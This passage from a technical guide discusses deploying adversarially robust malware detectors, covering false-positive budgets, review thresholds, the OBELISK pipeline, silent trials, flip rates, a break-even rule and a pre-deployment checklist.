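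If a service that classifies a million files a day loses two percentage points of accuracy, it assigns the wrong type to 20,000 more files a day. Nasr and colleagues point out that even a small drop would affect millions of users, and that attackers could train similar models to practise on. They did not pursue adversarial training further.

Google deployed a version of Magika in Gmail that is designed to be harder to copy. Magika's code and parameters were public, so attackers could work out their changes on an exact replica. The new version uses a secret key to scramble the input bytes with one round of an encryption method before the network processes them. A well-resourced attacker without the key had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who obtained both the key and the model could still evade detection.

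These numbers do not carry over to malware detectors that use binary features, because Magika's errors are confusions among 113 file types and the attack replaces bytes instead of adding features. Still, the loss of clean accuracy jumps when the bound rises from 10 to 15 bytes, which is a good reason to test several bounds before choosing one. Keeping a model secret may also sacrifice less accuracy than hardening it, as long as it stays secret.

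### Using the robust model as one signal among several

A product can keep its ordinary model and use a robust one only on the files that the ordinary model passes. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak et al., 2024) proposes an add-on scanner of this kind. The add-on never rechecks a file that the main model has flagged, so it cannot cause a new miss, but it can add false alarms, which count toward the product's overall limit. If a product may flag 0.1% of legitimate programs and the main model already flags 0.06%, the add-on may flag another 0.04%, or about 400 programs a day in the illustrative service of one million files.

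The product can also demand a higher score for blocking a file than for sending it to an analyst. Take the detector with lost separation from the earlier normal example, with thresholds at FPRs of 0.01% and 0.1%. In the illustrative service, with 1,000 malicious files a day, it would give:

| Score | Action | Legitimate files a day | Malicious files a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher threshold | Block | 100 | 453 |
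| Between the two | Review | 899 | 242 |
| Below the lower threshold | Allow | 998,001 | 305 |

Reviewing the 1,141 files at five minutes each would occupy about 12 people, and about one in five files would be malware. A team without that many reviewers has to raise the lower threshold or find a second check that takes less staff time.

Running the file in an emulator is one such check. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes OBELISK, a pipeline that includes this check. It first compares each file with 236 malware signatures and an allow-list of 2,648 Windows system files. A decision-tree model then scores the files that match neither. Files with a very low score pass, files with a very high score count as malware, and those in between go to the emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file. The version that trained fastest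 detected about 96% of malware at an FPR of about 1%.

The limit below which files skip the emulator was a weak point. When it was set high, attackers who injected harmless content into malware only had to fool the decision trees. The version without this limit was the most robust in almost every test, but it took at least four seconds per file on average because nearly every legitimate program went through the emulator. Anyone who puts an adversarially trained model in the middle of such a pipeline should test attacks on the whole pipeline, including the lower limit.

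OBELISK kept only the signatures that raised no false alarms on the training data, a rule that is easy to copy. The remaining signatures and the allow-list together classified about 13% of the test files correctly, with hardly any false alarms. They also stopped about 75% of attacks on the most robust version, but only about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them.

Like many others, the team used the test set to choose the threshold for the 1% false-positive rate. In a pipeline, changing the last stage's threshold cannot remove false alarms raised by an earlier stage.

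### Silent trials and checks after an update

In a silent trial, the new model scores live files and records its verdicts without acting on them. This tests the model on the deployment's own mix of programs, which no public dataset can reproduce. It also gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate before anyone examines an alert. If the model flags 150 of a million files in a day, and 999,000 of them are legitimate, its false-positive rate that day was at most about 0.015%, which is the rate if every alert was false.

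The trial's length should depend on traffic. At an FPR of 0.01%, the illustrative service collects 100 false alarms in a day, which is enough for a good estimate. A company that scans 10,000 files a day would need more than three months to collect as many. A silent trial provides little evidence of robustness, because attackers have no reason to adapt to a detector that isn't blocking anything.

The average FPR can also stay the same while the new model flags different legitimate programs, which users will notice. Suppose the old and new models each flag 100 of the same 100,000 legitimate programs, but only 40 programs are on both lists. The FPR is 0.1% for both models, but 60 programs that the old model accepted now trigger false alarms. The vendor's allow-list probably covers fewer of these new false alarms than of the old ones.

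Kozak and colleagues call these cases goodware flips, and use "malware flips" for malware that the old model caught and the new one misses. They found that adversarially trained replacements did suffer such setbacks, and more so at low false-positive rates. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses a general measure, the negative flip rate:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i \;\text{ and }\; f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\ne y_i\right]$$

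The negative flip rate is the share of the *N* files that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. A deployer should calculate it separately for legitimate programs and malware, because flagging a legitimate program and missing malware have very different consequences.

Robustness can regress in the same way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes samples for which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. Higher average accuracy under attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the new model resists every attack the old one did. Testing each new version on altered malware saved from earlier tests catches some of these cases with little effort.

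### A break-even rule

The earlier rule for choosing between two thresholds, which weighs extra detections against extra false alarms, also works for adversarial training. With *N* files a day and a base rate π, the extra false alarms number *N*(1 − π)Δ*F*, where Δ*F* is the rise in FPR. The extra detections depend on *a*, the share of malware that uses feature addition. Let Δ*D* be the gain in detection of unaltered malware and Δ*R* the gain for altered malware. The trained detector is then the better choice if

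$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}\;>\;\frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta F}{\pi\left[(1-a)\,\Delta D+a\,\Delta R\right]}$$

In a 2018 study by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, adversarial training with rFGSM raised the false-positive rate by 3.6 percentage points and detection of unaltered malware by 2.4 points. It raised detection by 64.7 points when the networks with and without this training each faced the strongest attack tested on them. If one file in a thousand is malware, scanning a million files a day would produce about 36,000 extra false alarms daily.

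| Share of malware altered | Extra detections a day | A miss must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | about 1,500 false alarms |
| 1% | 30 | about 1,190 |
| 10% | 86 | about 420 |
| 50% | 336 | about 107 |
| 100% | 647 | about 56 |

A team that considers one missed detection as bad as 100 false alarms would want this detector only if at least about 54% of the malware it faces used feature addition. But the baseline's FPR of 8.2% is already too high to deploy, so the example only illustrates how the method works.

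The share *a* is the hardest number to find. A team can look for it by checking whether malware that its current detector missed contains permissions or imports that the code never uses. Today's share may also underestimate the share over the detector's lifetime, because more attackers have a reason to use addition if the baseline stays in place and addition defeats it.

The rule also has a flaw as the table applies it, because it compares the trained network with a baseline at a different threshold. If both detectors run at the same FPR, the cost of false alarms drops out. Training then pays if

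$$a>\frac{L}{L+\Delta R}$$

Here *L* is the loss in detection of unaltered malware at that FPR. For the Drebin network that the *PAD* study trained with rFGSM, *L* was roughly 1.9 percentage points by the earlier estimate and Δ*R* was at most about 48 points, so the break-even share is about 4%. That share would be higher if the baseline caught some altered malware at its lowered threshold. This form of the rule requires less guesswork about costs and should be the main one wherever a matched comparison is available.

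Neither form replaces the false-positive budget, because a detector can pass the break-even test and still raise more alarms than the staff can handle. Overall rankings don't replace it either. *EXE-Bench*, by Ponte and colleagues, combines F1 at deployment, F1 over time, robustness and speed into one score. The score helps to narrow a list of candidates, but a detector's speed doesn't make up for false alarms beyond the budget.

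### Checks before deployment

The order of these checks matters, because a failure early in the list makes the later, more expensive ones unnecessary.

1. Write down the false-positive budget as a number of alarms per day, with separate limits for blocking and for review.
2. Test the baseline detector against that budget on recent legitimate programs. If it fails at any useful detection rate, improve the features or the data before considering adversarial training.
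3. Estimate how much of the malware that the deployment faces uses feature addition, now and over the detector's expected life.
4. Train candidates with a small bound and a small share of altered malware, then increase each separately. Use several random seeds, and include a monotone model for comparison.
5. Set every threshold on one set of legitimate programs and confirm the FPR on a newer set. Compare detection of unaltered malware only at the same realised FPR.
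6. Attack each candidate at its final threshold. Use at least one realistic attack that played no part in training, and one attacker who sees only verdicts, since in Rubik such an attacker often did more damage to the PGD-trained deep networks than one who knew the whole model.
7. Apply the break-even rule to the surviving candidates, with a low and a high estimate of the altered share.
8. Compare the best candidate with the current detector file by file. Examine every newly flagged legitimate program, and accept no alarms at all on the fixed list of system files and widely used software.
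9. Run a silent trial until it has produced enough false alarms to estimate the rate, and count them before and after the allow-list.
10. Let the model send files to review first. Allow it to block only above the stricter threshold, and keep the old version ready so that a bad release can be reversed within minutes.
11. Repeat steps 5 to 9 for each new version, adding any false alarm that reached users to the fixed list.
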